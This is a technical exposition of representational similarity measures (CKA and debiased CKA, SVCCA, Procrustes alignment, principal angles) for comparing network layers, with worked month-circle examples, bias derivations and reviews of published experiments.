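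They repeated the test on the encoders of ten of their translation transformers. Each encoder has twelve sublayers, so random guessing would be right 8 percent of the time. The table gives the percentage of correct matches.

| Measure | Convolutional layers | Transformer, sublayer output | Transformer, residual stream |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean canonical correlation | 1.4 | 94.9 | 90.9 |
| Mean squared canonical correlation | 10.6 | 95.3 | 95.2 |
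| SVCCA, mean | 9.9 | 89.5 | 75.9 |
| SVCCA, mean squared | 15.1 | 90.8 | 84.7 |
| Projection-weighted | 11.1 | 96.1 | 87.0 |
| Linear regression | 45.4 | 76.0 | 36.9 |
| Linear CKA | 99.3 | 86.0 | 73.6 |
| RBF CKA, σ = 0.4 of median | 99.1 | 89.1 | 98.1 |

In the convolutional networks, linear CKA was right 99.3 percent of the time and the best SVCCA variant 15.1 percent. Other truncation thresholds did not help SVCCA. Without division by the sizes of the two tables, the numerator of CKA reached only 22.2 percent, so the normalization matters a great deal. The accuracy of RBF CKA depended on its bandwidth and fell to 80.6 percent at a fraction of 0.2.

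In the transformers, every measure did much better than chance. In the residual stream, where one would follow a factor through a language model, linear CKA was among the weaker measures, behind plain canonical correlation. CKA's large advantage in 2019 was therefore a result about convolutional image classifiers. The test also checks only whether a measure ranks the right layer first, so it does not show that a score of 0.9 means a small change in shape.

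In a second experiment, Kornblith and colleagues compared the layers within single networks, repeating the layers of a convolutional network two, four or eight times. Accuracy rose from 93.9 to 94.8 percent at double the depth, then fell to 93.7 percent at four times and 91.3 percent at eight times. In the deepest network, more than half of the layers had a high CKA similarity to the last layer, which suggested that the later layers were contributing very little. To check this, Kornblith and colleagues trained a simple classifier (a regularised logistic regression) on the activations of every layer. The classifier's accuracy improved steadily with depth in the shallower networks, but in the deepest one it stopped improving less than halfway through.

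The agreement between the two methods is good evidence that those layers added nothing useful for telling the ten classes apart. For a single factor such as the month, the equivalent check would be to train a classifier for the month on each layer, because the CKA score can be high even when some months have merged.

### Unrelated points that score 0.997

CKA remains well defined when a layer has more coordinates than there are data points, but the score is then close to 1 even for noise.

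Suppose two unrelated layers each contain n points, and all p coordinates of each point are independent random numbers with mean 0 and variance 1. The dot product of a point with itself is a sum of p squares, so it is about p. The dot product of two different points is a sum of p random terms of either sign, so it averages 0 and has a typical size of √p. With 4,096 coordinates, each layer's table of dot products has diagonal entries of about 4,096 and other entries typically about 64 in size. Both tables are therefore close to 4,096 times the identity matrix, which has ones on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere.

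In the numerator of CKA, the n diagonal entries contribute p² each, while the products of the other entries cancel on average. In the denominator, the diagonal again contributes np², and the other n(n − 1) entries contribute p each. The score is approximately

np² / (np² + n(n − 1)p) = p/(p + n − 1).

Centring the columns changes this to p/(p + n). For twelve points in 4,096 dimensions the result is 4,096/4,108, or 0.997.

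In *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026) prove that even if two layers share part of their signal, the score approaches 1 as the layers get wider and n stays fixed, whatever its true value. With twelve points in 4,096 dimensions, two such layers with a true CKA of 0.25 would score about 0.998. Scores would range only from 0.997 for unrelated layers to 1 for identical ones.

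Month centroids contain signal as well as noise. In the earlier example of a circle of radius 1 with a remainder of variance 9, if the error is spread evenly over thousands of coordinates and is independent between the layers, linear CKA for the double winding would be about 0.04 with 84 prompts per month, 0.30 with ten and 0.94 with one, although the true score is 0. A researcher with few prompts could easily conclude that a layer had preserved the circle when it had merged opposite months.

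Noise can also lower the score. *Discovering alternative solutions beyond the simplicity bias in recurrent neural networks* (2025) compares two representations that are identical except for strong irrelevant noise in one. Their CKA falls to the order of √(k/P) or less, where k is the number of dimensions the shared representation spans and P is the number of data points. For twelve months arranged in a circle, k is 2 and P is 12, so √(k/P) is about 0.41.

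Murphy, Zylberberg and Fyshe (2024), in *Correcting Biased Centered Kernel Alignment Measures in Biological and Artificial Neural Networks*, demonstrated CKA's upward bias on random data and brain recordings. They compared a 1,024 × 1,024 random matrix with other random matrices that had 1,024 rows and between 10 and 250,000 columns. CKA rose with the number of columns, although the matrices were unrelated.

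They then compared two image classifiers with the brain responses of people looking at the same pictures. For the functional MRI recordings of responses to 720 pictures, the correct picture order scored only slightly higher than a shuffled one. For magnetoencephalography, which records magnetic fields outside the head, the two scores were equal. Without the shuffled comparison, both results would have looked like evidence that the classifiers resemble the brain.

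### Debiasing and shuffling

Since the bias comes from the diagonal, statisticians modified the RV coefficient in 2009 to leave the diagonal out. In the simulations that Josse and Holmes describe, two groups of variables started out unrelated and gradually became more correlated. The ordinary coefficient ranged only from 0.85 to 0.99, while the version without the diagonal ranged from 0 to 1.

Removing the diagonal alone leaves a small bias, because centring has already spread some of the diagonal's effect over the other entries. Debiased CKA, which Kornblith and colleagues added in an updated version of their paper, also corrects for this. Let K and L be the two tables of dot products with zeros on their diagonals, and let S(·) be the sum of all entries of a matrix. The corrected numerator is

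H(K, L) = [tr(KL) + S(K)S(L)/((n − 1)(n − 2)) − 2S(KL)/(n − 2)] / (n(n − 3)),

and debiased CKA = H(K, L)/√(H(K, K) · H(L, L)). If one averages H(K, L) over all possible orders of the months in one layer, the result is exactly 0. A score of 0 therefore means no more agreement than a random order would give, and a negative score means less.

For ordinary CKA, the average over all orders has a simple formula, which Josse and Holmes also give:

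average = √(ββ′)/(n − 1), with β = (Σλᵢ)²/Σλᵢ².

The quantity β is an effective number of dimensions. It is 1 if the points lie on a line, 2 for the month circle, and at most 11 for twelve centred points. Two layers of equal width can therefore have different amounts of bias if one spreads its variance over more directions.

| Circle compared with | Linear CKA | Average after shuffling | Debiased CKA |
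|---|---|---|---|
| Turned circle | 1 | 0.18 | 1 |
| Stretched threefold | 0.78 | 0.14 | 0.77 |
| Folded | 0.69 | 0.15 | 0.66 |
| Wound twice | 0 | 0.18 | −0.22 |

The double winding has a negative score, lower than a random order would get, because it places January and July together, whereas the circle places them as far apart as possible.

Noise that is independent and spread evenly over thousands of coordinates affects almost only the diagonal, so it has very little effect on debiased CKA. The double winding would score about −0.22 with either ten or 84 prompts per month. In tests by Murphy and colleagues, the debiased score was zero for random matrices of every width and for shuffled brain data, and slightly positive for functional MRI data in the correct order. Early visual areas matched the classifiers' early layers best only when the score was debiased, which agrees with previous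 studies.

Debiasing does not remove errors that the two layers share. Both sets of centroids usually come from the same prompts, and the residual stream carries much of each prompt's remainder from one layer to the next. The centroid errors in the two layers are then similar for reasons unrelated to the month. Computing each layer's centroids from a different half of the prompts avoids this.

Debiased CKA also has no threshold above which a score is unlikely to be chance. The shuffling check for SVCCA, known as a permutation test, supplies one here too. With K shuffles of one layer's rows, Gröger and colleagues define

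p-value = (1 + number of shuffled scores at least as high as the real one) / (K + 1).

They recommend at least 200 shuffles; 200 shuffles make the smallest possible p-value 1/201. They also calculate a calibrated score, (s − τ)/(1 − τ), and set negative values to 0. Here s is the real score and τ is the value that only 5 percent of the shuffled scores exceed. The calibration works for any measure with a known maximum, including SVCCA, and for CKA it closely matches the debiased version. If a researcher searches many pairs of layers and reports only the highest score, each shuffle must go through the same search, with the same new order in every layer.

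The permutation test assumes that if the layers were unrelated, any order of the rows would be equally likely. This assumption fits poorly for a factor such as the number of characters in a line, with 150 levels, because neighbouring counts have similar vectors in any layer where the curve is smooth. Two smooth curves can then score higher than nearly all random orders without having much else in common. Gröger and colleagues advise using restricted shuffles that preserve this dependence, such as moving whole blocks of rows. Shifting every level by the same number of places also preserves it, but this doesn't work for the months, because shifting them around their circle only rotates it, and a rotated circle scores 1.

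A low p-value is also weaker evidence than it may appear. Gröger and colleagues reexamined the claim that vision and language models become more alike as they grow, using 1,024 image-text pairs and 204 model pairs. Every model pair was significantly more similar than chance. But after calibration, the correlation between linear CKA and the language model's capability fell from 0.86 to 0.45, and scores no longer rose systematically with model size. Two adjacent layers of one transformer are far more closely related than a vision model and a language model, so their similarity will almost certainly be significant, and only the size of the score is informative.

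## Procrustes alignment from 2021 to 2023

A CKA score measures how well the distances in two layers agree, but it doesn't give the rotation that would map one layer's months onto the next layer's. Procrustes alignment computes that rotation, applies it and measures the difference that remains. It is named after a bandit in Greek myth who stretched his guests or cut off their limbs to fit his bed, but the basic method allows no stretching. Researchers first used it to match the results of factor analyses. Crosilla's *Procrustes Analysis and Geodetic Sciences* traces it from Schönemann's 1966 solution to a version with a scaling factor that Schönemann and Carroll published in 1970.

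### The best rotation in four steps

Given the representation matrices X and Y of two layers, the orthogonal Procrustes problem is to find the orthogonal matrix Q that makes ‖Y − XQ‖² as small as possible. The solution takes four steps:

1. Centre both matrices by subtracting their column means.
2. Form the cross-product matrix C = XᵀY.
3. Take its singular value decomposition, C = UΣVᵀ. U and V are orthogonal, and Σ has the singular values σ₁ ≥ σ₂ ≥ … ≥ 0 on its diagonal.
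4. Multiply the two orthogonal factors: Q = UVᵀ.

Williams, Kornblith and colleagues give a short proof in *Generalized Shape Metrics on Neural Representations* (2021). Expanding the square gives ‖X‖² + ‖Y‖² − 2 tr(QᵀC), and only the last term depends on Q. Substituting the decomposition turns the trace into Σσᵢzᵢ, where the zᵢ are the diagonal entries of the orthogonal matrix VᵀQᵀU. No entry of an orthogonal matrix exceeds 1, so the trace is at most Σσᵢ. It reaches that value when VᵀQᵀU is the identity matrix, which means Q = UVᵀ. The transpose, VUᵀ, rotates Y onto X instead.

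The Procrustes similarity is the cosine between the rotated matrix XQ and Y:

r = (σ₁ + σ₂ + …) / (‖X‖ ‖Y‖).

If the researcher also allows one overall scale s, the best choice is s = Σσᵢ/‖X‖². The share of Y's variance that then remains is the Procrustes residual,

‖Y − sXQ‖² / ‖Y‖² = 1 − r².

For the circle of months and its threefold stretch, C has 18 and 6 on its diagonal, so its singular values add up to 24. With ‖X‖² = 12 and ‖Y‖² = 60, the similarity is 24/√720 = 0.89 and the residual is 0.20. The best scale is 2, so the fitted shape is a circle of radius 2, halfway between the ellipse's half-axes of 3 and 1. In the folded layer, only sin t matches a coordinate of the circle, so the singular values add up to 6, the similarity is 0.64 and the residual is 0.59. For the double winding, C is zero, so the similarity is also zero.

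All three methods use closely related matrices. The numerator of linear CKA is the sum of the squared singular values of C, while the numerator of Procrustes similarity is the sum of the singular values themselves. If a researcher whitens both layers before aligning them, the singular values become the canonical correlations and r becomes their mean.

Q may include a reflection. Williams and colleagues also give the solution for rotations alone, which differs only when C has a negative determinant. The smallest singular value then counts as negative. If the months run around a circle in opposite directions in the two layers, allowing only rotations lowers the similarity in two dimensions from 1 to 0. A rotation through a third dimension can reverse a flat circle, so the difference disappears in the full residual stream, where twelve centroids always leave dimensions unused. The difference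 matters only after a researcher has reduced both layers to a few principal components.

### Why a true distance

Williams and colleagues wanted to compare thousands of networks at once, for instance by clustering similar ones. Many clustering methods assume a metric, which is a distance that is zero only between equivalent representations, is the same in both directions, and satisfies the triangle inequality (the distance between two points is never greater than the total distance through a third). The R² of a linear regression is not symmetric. Subtracting a symmetric similarity score from 1 gives a symmetric result, but it can violate the triangle inequality.

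Suppose three successive layers hold the months on a circle, an ellipse three times as long as it is wide, and an ellipse ten times as long as it is wide, all with the same axes. One minus the Procrustes similarity is 0.11 for the first step, 0.02 for the second, and 0.23 between the first and third layers. The two steps add up to only 0.13, so this measure violates the triangle inequality. The angle θ = arccos r, where r is the similarity, satisfies it. The steps are then 26.6 and 12.7 degrees, and the direct distance is exactly their sum, 39.3 degrees.

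The proof that θ is a metric relies on rotations preserving distances and on two successive rotations being equivalent to a single rotation. If one rotation aligns X with Z and another aligns Z with Y, together they align X with Y, though perhaps not as closely as possible. The best direct rotation does at least as well, so the distance from X to Y cannot exceed the sum of the distances from X to Z and from Z to Y. The argument fails for general stretches because they change distances. A second version keeps the size of the shapes and uses the smallest value of ‖Y − XQ‖ as the distance. Williams and colleagues also turn linear CKA into a metric by taking its arccosine.

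One minus the Procrustes similarity can violate the triangle inequality in real data. Williams and colleagues used it to compare 48 regions of the mouse brain by their responses to a film, and found that 17 of the 1,128 pairs violated the inequality at least once. Among 100,000 sampled pairs of image classifiers, compared at their first layer, 10,128 did. Replacing the subtraction with the arccosine also changed how the brain regions clustered. The choice makes no difference when comparing only two adjacent layers, since θ, r and 1 − r² contain the same information, but it matters when adding up changes over many layers.

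The definition requires two layers of equal width, which the residual stream provides. *Soft Matching Distance* (2023) gives a form for unequal widths. *What Representational Similarity Measures Imply about Decodable Information* (2024) proves that, after suitable normalization, the Procrustes distance constrains the average decoding distance, which compares what decoders extract from the two representations. Those decoders are fitted to each layer separately, so a small distance does not imply that a later layer could decode both with the same fixed weights.

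### Networks as paths

*Deep Networks as Paths on the Manifold of Neural Representations* (Lange, Kwok and colleagues, 2023) develops the idea that, with a true distance, each layer is a point in a space of shapes and a network is a path through it. A layer that only rotates or rescales its input adds no length to the path. The correct labels, coded as a matrix with one row per image, are another point in the space, so we can measure how directly the path approaches them.

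Lange and colleagues trained residual networks of various depths and widths on CIFAR-10, along with VGG networks, an older convolutional design. They trained every model from five random starting points and compared its layers on 1,000 test images. Their distances were the arccosine of a CKA variant that omits the diagonal and the Procrustes angle θ, which they computed from each layer's top 100 principal components. They did not whiten the data, whereas the previous year's preprint, *Neural Networks as Paths through the Space of Representations* (2022), had used full whitening, so a layer that only stretched those components would also have had a step length of zero.

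The paths gradually approached the labels, but by a long, indirect route. Models of different architectures followed nearly the same path on CIFAR-10, while models trained on TinyImageNet branched off from it. Steps were longer after training than before, particularly in shallow networks. Steps in very deep networks were small on average, but a few were about as large as the largest in any other model.

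Lange and colleagues measured the interior angle between successive steps, which is 180 degrees if the path continues straight. After training, the angles concentrated just above 90 degrees, and the turns became sharper in wide, shallow networks. The researchers had expected training to straighten the paths. Random directions in a high-dimensional space are also nearly perpendicular, but this does not explain the result, because the paths were straighter before training.

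In the month example, the circle and the two ellipses lie on a straight path because the second layer continues the first one's stretch. If the second layer kept the ellipse and added a new coordinate proportional to cos 2t, the path would turn by 90 degrees. If it changed the ellipse back into a circle, the interior angle would be 0. One would therefore expect right angles if each block made a kind of change unrelated to the previous block's. It is unclear whether this happened in the trained classifiers, since their steps combined the effects of every property of the images.

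Lange and colleagues split each step into progress towards the labels and deviation from the shortest route. Deeper networks had less of both per step, and wider networks deviated less. This fits their suggestion that a layer with few parameters cannot always take the most direct route. They also considered that networks might follow short paths under some other distance, or be inefficient. They caution that these distances may not measure how complex a layer's computation is, because undoing a computation can be harder than performing it, but a distance is the same in both directions.

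### A ladder of fits

A distance reduces the change between two layers to one number. To find out what kind of change it was, one can fit increasingly flexible maps from one layer to the next and record how much variance each leaves unexplained. Gower (1975), in *Generalized procrustes analysis*, studied the intermediate fits, which translate, rotate, reflect and scale sets of points, and applied them to many sets at once. For two layers, the ladder is:

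- no change, Y ≈ X
- shift, Y ≈ X + b
- rotation, Y ≈ XQ + b
- rotation with scale, Y ≈ sXQ + b
- any linear map, Y ≈ XM + b

Here b is a constant vector added to every row. The table gives the squared error of the best fit on each rung, divided by the variance of the next layer summed over the twelve months. Values above 1 mean the fit is worse than predicting the average point for every month.

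| Fit from the circle | Turned | Stretched threefold | Folded | Wound twice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No change | 2.00 | 0.40 | 1.63 | 2.00 |
| Shift | 2.00 | 0.40 | 1.00 | 2.00 |
| Rotation | 0 | 0.40 | 1.00 | 2.00 |
| Rotation with scale | 0 | 0.20 | 0.59 | 1.00 |
| Any linear map | 0 | 0 | 0.18 | 1.00 |

The type of map that lowers the error indicates the kind of change. The turned circle needs only a rotation. For the stretched circle, a common scale removes half of the remaining error, and unequal scaling removes the rest. The fold leaves an error of 0.18 even after the best linear map, because |cos t| is not a weighted sum of cos t and sin t. For the double winding, no linear map does better than predicting the average point every time.

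The error on the "no change" rung increases when a shape moves into another plane, but CKA and Procrustes similarity are unaffected. For the turned circle, the error is 2.00 and both similarities are 1.

The Procrustes residual is the same in both directions, but the error of the linear fit can differ. An error in the forward fit means that the next layer contains something that is not linear in the old one, while an error in the backward fit means that part of the old shape is lost to any linear map. The best linear map from the folded months back to the circle leaves 0.50 of the circle's variance unexplained, because the fold removes cos t. For the saddle's rim from the CKA example, where the next layer keeps the circle and adds 1.06 cos 2t, the forward fit leaves 0.36 of the variance unexplained, more than for the fold, but the backward fit has no error.

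Csiszárik, Kőrösi-Szabó and colleagues (2021), in *Similarity and Matching of Neural Network Representations*, used several of these fits on pairs of separately trained image classifiers. They solved the same least-squares problem for unrestricted linear maps, orthogonal matrices, and linear maps of limited rank, which carry only a chosen number of directions. They then passed one network's activations through the fitted map into the remaining layers of the other network and measured accuracy. In later layers, orthogonal matrices did as well as unrestricted linear maps, which can also stretch the activations.

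The least-squares fits worked fairly well at many layers but ruined accuracy at several others. Maps trained directly on the second network's outputs did much better. Squared error therefore does not reliably show whether a map preserves the part of the geometry that the network uses.

### Separating rotation from stretch

The top rung of the ladder gives a matrix M that may both turn and stretch. The polar decomposition separates the two. If M = ASBᵀ is the singular value decomposition of M, then

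M = (ABᵀ)(BSBᵀ).

ABᵀ is a rotation, and BSBᵀ stretches along the perpendicular axes in B by the amounts on the diagonal of S. For the stretched circle, the rotation is the identity and the stretch factors are 3 and 1. The ratio of the largest to the smallest stretch factor is a convenient measure of how much a layer distorts the shape.

The rotation in M can differ from the Procrustes rotation. They agree when the first layer spreads its points equally along every direction, as on a circle. Suppose instead that the months start on the ellipse (2 cos t, sin t) and the next layer adds the first coordinate to the second, giving (2 cos t, 2 cos t + sin t). The polar decomposition of M, which doesn't depend on the points, gives a rotation of 27 degrees, with stretches of 1.62 and 0.62. Procrustes alignment finds the rotation that best fits these particular points, so the ellipse's long axis has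 more influence and the result is 39 degrees. Anyone reporting "the rotation between layers" should state which one they used.

### Where the rotation is undetermined

In both methods, the data determine the rotation only for directions in which the points vary. The centroids of the twelve months span at most eleven dimensions of a residual stream that may have 4,096. An orthogonal matrix of that size has 8,386,560 free parameters, and the centroids fix at most 44,990 of them, or about half a percent. Software for the singular value decomposition still returns complete matrices U and V, filling the unused columns with perpendicular directions that can differ between programs.

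This makes angles read from the full matrix unreliable. When the circle moves from coordinates 1 and 2 to coordinates 3 and 4, Q must send axis 1 to axis 3 and axis 2 to axis 4, but the months do not constrain where it sends axes 3 and 4. Q fits the months perfectly whether it sends those two axes to axes 1 and 2 or to the negatives of axes 1 and 2. In the first case, Q leaves two directions unchanged and reverses two others, so its rotation angles are 0 and 180 degrees. In the second, it turns every direction by 90 degrees.

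Principal angles avoid the arbitrary part by comparing only the subspaces that the two shapes occupy. The smallest principal angle is the smallest angle between any direction in one subspace and any direction in the other. Each further angle is the smallest between directions perpendicular to those already used. If the columns of B_X and B_Y are perpendicular unit vectors that span the first and second subspaces respectively, the singular values of B_XᵀB_Y are the cosines of the angles.

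For the turned circle, both principal angles are 90 degrees, however the software completes Q. They are 0 for the stretched, folded and doubly wound months, which stay in the original plane. They are also 0 if a layer moves every month one place forward around the circle within the same plane, but the angle between each month's vectors before and after the layer is then 30 degrees. Measuring this angle as well as the principal angles distinguishes a tilt of the plane from a turn within it.

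Principal angles weight every direction equally, so a researcher should compute them only for the few components that stand out from sampling error, not for all eleven dimensions. Two random planes in 4,096 dimensions typically have principal angles of about 89 degrees, so an angle near 90 degrees shows only that the planes are no closer than random ones.

Even within the span of the months, the best-fitting rotation can be partly arbitrary. In the folded layer, the cross-product matrix has only one nonzero singular value, which corresponds to sin t. The rotation can therefore send the direction that held cos t anywhere perpendicular to the sin t direction without affecting the fit. For the double winding, every rotation fits equally badly.

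### Held-out prompts and held-out months

Pospisil, Larsen and colleagues (2023), in *Estimating Shape Distances on Neural Representations with Limited Samples*, analysed how a rotation with so much freedom can also fit noise. With many coordinates and few inputs, the best rotation for the sample fits accidental correlations, so the estimated distance is too small. The error is largest when the two representations are truly far apart. In their bounds, the error shrinks with the square root of the number of inputs, so halving it takes four times as many inputs. Doubling the width requires two to four times as many inputs to keep the error the same. Williams and colleagues had seen a similar effect in convolutional layers, where one version of the distance was still rising after 10,000 test images.

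Pospisil and colleagues propose an estimator with less bias but more variance, and let the user choose the balance. When the input factor is the month, however, there are only twelve levels to sample, so extra prompts can only make each centroid more accurate.

The bias is severe for twelve points in 4,096 dimensions. Two layers of independent random numbers have a Procrustes similarity of about 0.999, because the points in each layer are all nearly the same distance apart and a rotation can carry any such arrangement onto any other.

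Real centroids contain both signal and noise. The table adds Procrustes similarity to the earlier CKA scores for a noisy circle that winds around twice in the next layer. Both scores should be 0.

| Prompts per month | Linear CKA | Procrustes similarity |
|---|---|---|
| 84 | 0.04 | 0.30 |
| 10 | 0.30 | 0.74 |
| 1 | 0.94 | 0.99 |

Procrustes similarity is the more vulnerable of the two here. To address this, one can split each month's prompts into two halves, compute each half's centroids in both layers, fit the shift, rotation and scale on one half, and apply the same fit to the other half to get a held-out residual. In the example, the rotation matches the circle to accidental noise in the next layer. The other half has different noise, so the apparent agreement averages zero on that half.

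Passing this test shows that the rotation depends on stable positions of the months rather than on the particular prompts sampled. A more demanding split puts offsets 1 to 42 in one half and 43 to 84 in the other, which tests whether the same rotation holds for different offsets. Even a perfect rotation will leave some error, because the test centroids have sampling error. Comparing two halves within the same layer gives a rough estimate of this error.

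A rotation that fits held-out prompts may still not capture anything general about months. Suppose all twelve centroids are equally far apart in both layers, forming a regular simplex, the higher-dimensional counterpart of a tetrahedron. A rotation can then match the layers perfectly under any assignment of months to corners. If the centroids' positions are stable, the rotation will also fit new prompts, even though it amounts to a list of twelve separate matches.

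Testing on held-out levels reveals this. The researcher fits the rotation on eleven months, using only their means for centring, and predicts the position of the twelfth. On the turned circle, eleven months determine the plane and the rotation, so the prediction is exact. On the simplex, the missing month lies in a direction perpendicular to all the differences among the other eleven. The fitted rotation is arbitrary in that direction, and predicting the average of the eleven would usually be better. Accurate predictions for held-out months are therefore evidence that one rotation applies to the whole shape.

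For a factor with many ordered levels, such as the number of characters in a line, leaving out one level is too easy a test, because the levels on either side nearly determine its position. Leaving out a block of adjacent levels is a harder test. Both tests matter most for the most flexible map, which always fits twelve centroids perfectly when they span eleven dimensions. Extra flexibility can increase the error on held-out data.

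### Three methods on four cases

With exact coordinates and no noise, the three methods give these scores for the step from the circle to the next layer.

| Next layer | SVCCA at 99% | Linear CKA | Procrustes similarity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Turned | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Stretched threefold | 1 | 0.78 | 0.89 |
| Folded | 0.5 | 0.69 | 0.64 |
| Wound twice | 0 | 0 | 0 |

An SVCCA score of 1 with lower scores on the other two measures suggests a stretch, provided that truncation has kept the same directions in both layers and the centroids span fewer dimensions than they could. CKA and Procrustes similarity rank the four cases in the same order, but the gap between stretch and fold is 0.09 for CKA and 0.25 for Procrustes, because CKA gives less weight to low-variance directions.

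None of the three measures reliably detects merged months. When neighbouring months merge in pairs, as in the earlier CKA example, SVCCA and Procrustes similarity are both 0.97, higher than the CKA score of 0.93.

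## Scores set by a few high-variance directions

Two layers can score high for reasons unrelated to the factor under study. Suppose a researcher puts each month into two contexts, a question and a statement, and compares all 24 activation vectors without averaging them. In layer A, a month with angle t is at (cos t, sin t, 3) in the question and (cos t, sin t, −3) in the statement. The next layer keeps the context coordinate but doubles the angle, giving (cos 2t, sin 2t, ±3). The context coordinate has a variance of 9 and the two month coordinates have a total variance of 1, so context accounts for 90 percent of the variance in both layers.

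Linear CKA between the two layers is 0.994, even though cos 2t and sin 2t are uncorrelated with both original month coordinates, so none of the month layout is linearly preserved. The high score comes from the context coordinate, which gives the only nonzero entry of XᵀY, 24 × 9 = 216. XᵀX and YᵀY both have 12, 12 and 216 on the diagonal, so CKA is 216²/(216² + 12² + 12²). Procrustes similarity is 216/240, or 0.90. The canonical correlations are 1, 0 and 0, with a mean of 0.33. If the researcher first averages each month over the two contexts, the context values of +3 and −3 cancel, and all three measures give 0.

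Corrections for chance agreement don't help, because the agreement about context is real. Debiased CKA is also 0.994. A permutation test that shuffles all 24 rows would almost certainly give the smallest possible p-value, since nearly every random order mixes questions with statements. A better test reorders the months only within each context. With the same new order in both contexts, the shuffled scores average 0.995, and the real score of 0.994 is the lowest any order can produce.

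The table shows how the scores change with the share of variance that the context holds. The months are equally unrelated in every row.

| Context's share of variance | Linear CKA | Procrustes similarity | Mean canonical correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 33% | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| 50% | 0.67 | 0.50 | 0.33 |
| 90% | 0.994 | 0.90 | 0.33 |
| 99% | 0.99995 | 0.99 | 0.33 |

SVCCA matches the last column while the context's share is below 98 percent. Between 98 and 99 percent, the context and one month direction together reach the 99 percent threshold, so truncation drops the other month direction from each layer and the score is 0.5. At 99 percent and above, truncation removes both month directions from each layer and the score rises to 1.

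### Variance and squared variance

Cloos, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Differentiable Optimization of Similarity Scores Between Models and Brains*, derived how much each principal component contributes to the two scores. They replaced one component's pattern across the inputs with random noise of the same variance, left the other components alone, and compared the altered data with the original. When there are many inputs, the noise is nearly uncorrelated with the original patterns, so the replaced component adds almost nothing to the numerator of either score. If λᵢ is the variance of component i and the noise replaces component k, then

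Procrustes similarity ≈ 1 − λₖ/Σλᵢ

linear CKA ≈ 1 − λₖ²/Σλᵢ².

Losing a component lowers Procrustes similarity in proportion to the component's variance and CKA in proportion to the square of that variance. In the context example, each of the two month components holds 5 percent of the variance. Losing both lowers Procrustes similarity by 0.05 + 0.05 = 0.10. It lowers CKA by (0.05² + 0.05²)/(0.90² + 0.05² + 0.05²), or 0.006.

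Cloos and colleagues tested the formulas on neural recordings from five monkey experiments by scrambling one component at a time, and the scores closely matched the predictions. The approximation is rougher for twelve centroids, because two random lists of twelve numbers often correlate by chance.

Converting a similarity to an angle makes small losses near the top of the scale easier to see. On a scale where 1 is an angle of zero and 0 is a right angle, the context example scores 0.93 for CKA and 0.71 for Procrustes. But the conversion cannot change which of two layer pairs scores higher.

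### Building data with a high score

Cloos and colleagues tested what a high similarity score guarantees. They started with random noise of the same size as a neural recording from a monkey and adjusted it by gradient ascent until a chosen similarity measure came close to its maximum. Along the way, they recorded how well the artificial data predicted each principal component of the recording. They also trained a classifier to decode what the monkey was doing or seeing, such as whether it had to attend to the color or the motion of dots on a screen.

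The artificial data matched the component with the most variance first. It matched components with less variance later, at much higher scores under CKA than under the angular version of Procrustes. When Cloos and colleagues replaced a recording with random numbers that had the same variance along each component, they got nearly the same curves. So when the data matched each component depended largely on the distribution of variance, not on anything particular to neurons.

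In a recording of 1,220 neurons from the frontal eye field, a brain region involved in eye movements, the artificial data reached a CKA near 1 while the classifier still decoded the color-or-motion cue less accurately than from the real neurons. No single threshold defined a good score, since an angular Procrustes score above 0.5 was enough to decode most of the cue information in a prefrontal cortex recording, but the frontal eye field required more than 0.8. Cloos and colleagues also optimized two measures at once and found that a high angular Procrustes score required a high CKA, while a high CKA allowed a wide range of angular Procrustes scores. They acknowledge that these experiments partly reflect the behavior of gradient ascent, but the formulas for scrambled components do not depend on it.

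The same paper contains a close counterpart of the context coordinate, which is the change in neurons' firing over a trial that is common to all experimental conditions. Cloos and colleagues isolated this common time course by averaging the activity over conditions, and used it as a baseline. Recurrent networks trained on the same task resembled the full recording more than this baseline did under some similarity measures but not others. For a factor such as the month, an equivalent baseline would contain only the context differences, with every month at the same point.

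### Blocks, deleted components and moved points

An early sign of the problem came from image classifiers. In *Do Wide and Deep Networks Learn the Same Things?*, Nguyen, Raghu and Kornblith (2020) trained residual networks of many widths and depths and computed debiased CKA between all pairs of layers in each network. In the larger networks, a long run of consecutive layers had very high similarity, which appeared as a bright square in a heatmap of the scores. They called this pattern the block structure. Smaller networks also developed it when trained on less data, so it depended on network size relative to the amount of training data.

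The layers within a block shared a first principal component that held most of their variance. As that component's fraction of the variance approaches 1, CKA approaches the squared cosine between the two layers' first components. Removing the first component from every layer made the block almost disappear from the heatmap.

In this case, the high scores and the dominant shared component coincided with layers that did little for the task. Classifiers trained on the activations improved little from one layer of a block to the next, and deleting some of these layers barely affected the network's accuracy. But a classifier for ten image classes tests only one property of the images, and others could still have changed inside the block.

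Ding, Denain and Steinhardt (2021), in *Grounding Representation Similarity with Statistical Testing*, tested the measures against known losses of information. They deleted the principal components of BERT's last layer one at a time, starting with the smallest, and compared the remaining activations with the originals after each deletion. They counted a change as detectable once it exceeded the typical difference between two copies of BERT trained from different random seeds. To measure the damage, they trained a linear classifier to tell positive from negative film reviews. Its accuracy was 80 percent on the full activations, compared with 50 percent for guessing.

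| Measure | Components deleted before the change was detectable | Classifier accuracy at that point |
|---|---|---|
| Projection-weighted canonical correlation | about 55% | 75% |
| Procrustes | about 85% | 70% |
| Linear CKA | 97% | 63% |

Canonical correlation failed in the opposite way. Its projection-weighted version gave a larger distance between the seventh layers of two separately trained copies than between the seventh layer and any other layer of the same copy. CKA did not, and Procrustes could distinguish layers that were at least four or five layers apart. Ding and colleagues suggest that random seeds add noise mainly to the less important components, which canonical correlation weights too heavily.

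They then collected many representations, measured the gap between each one's accuracy and the best one's, and calculated the rank correlation between this gap and the similarity measure's distance. A correlation of 1 would mean that the representations had the same order by accuracy gap as by distance.

| What varied | Accuracy on | Linear CKA | Procrustes | Projection-weighted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
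| Seed and layer | Film reviews | 0.91 | 0.89 | 0.83 |
| Seed and deleted components | Film reviews | 0.75 | 0.86 | 0.87 |
| Fine-tuning seed | Misleading sentence pairs | 0.46 | 0.55 | 0.57 |

The misleading pairs share many words, but one sentence does not follow from the other. Procrustes was never far from the best measure in these tests, which is the main empirical argument for preferring it. No measure did well on a harder set where both the pretraining and fine-tuning seeds varied, with all rank correlations below 0.25.

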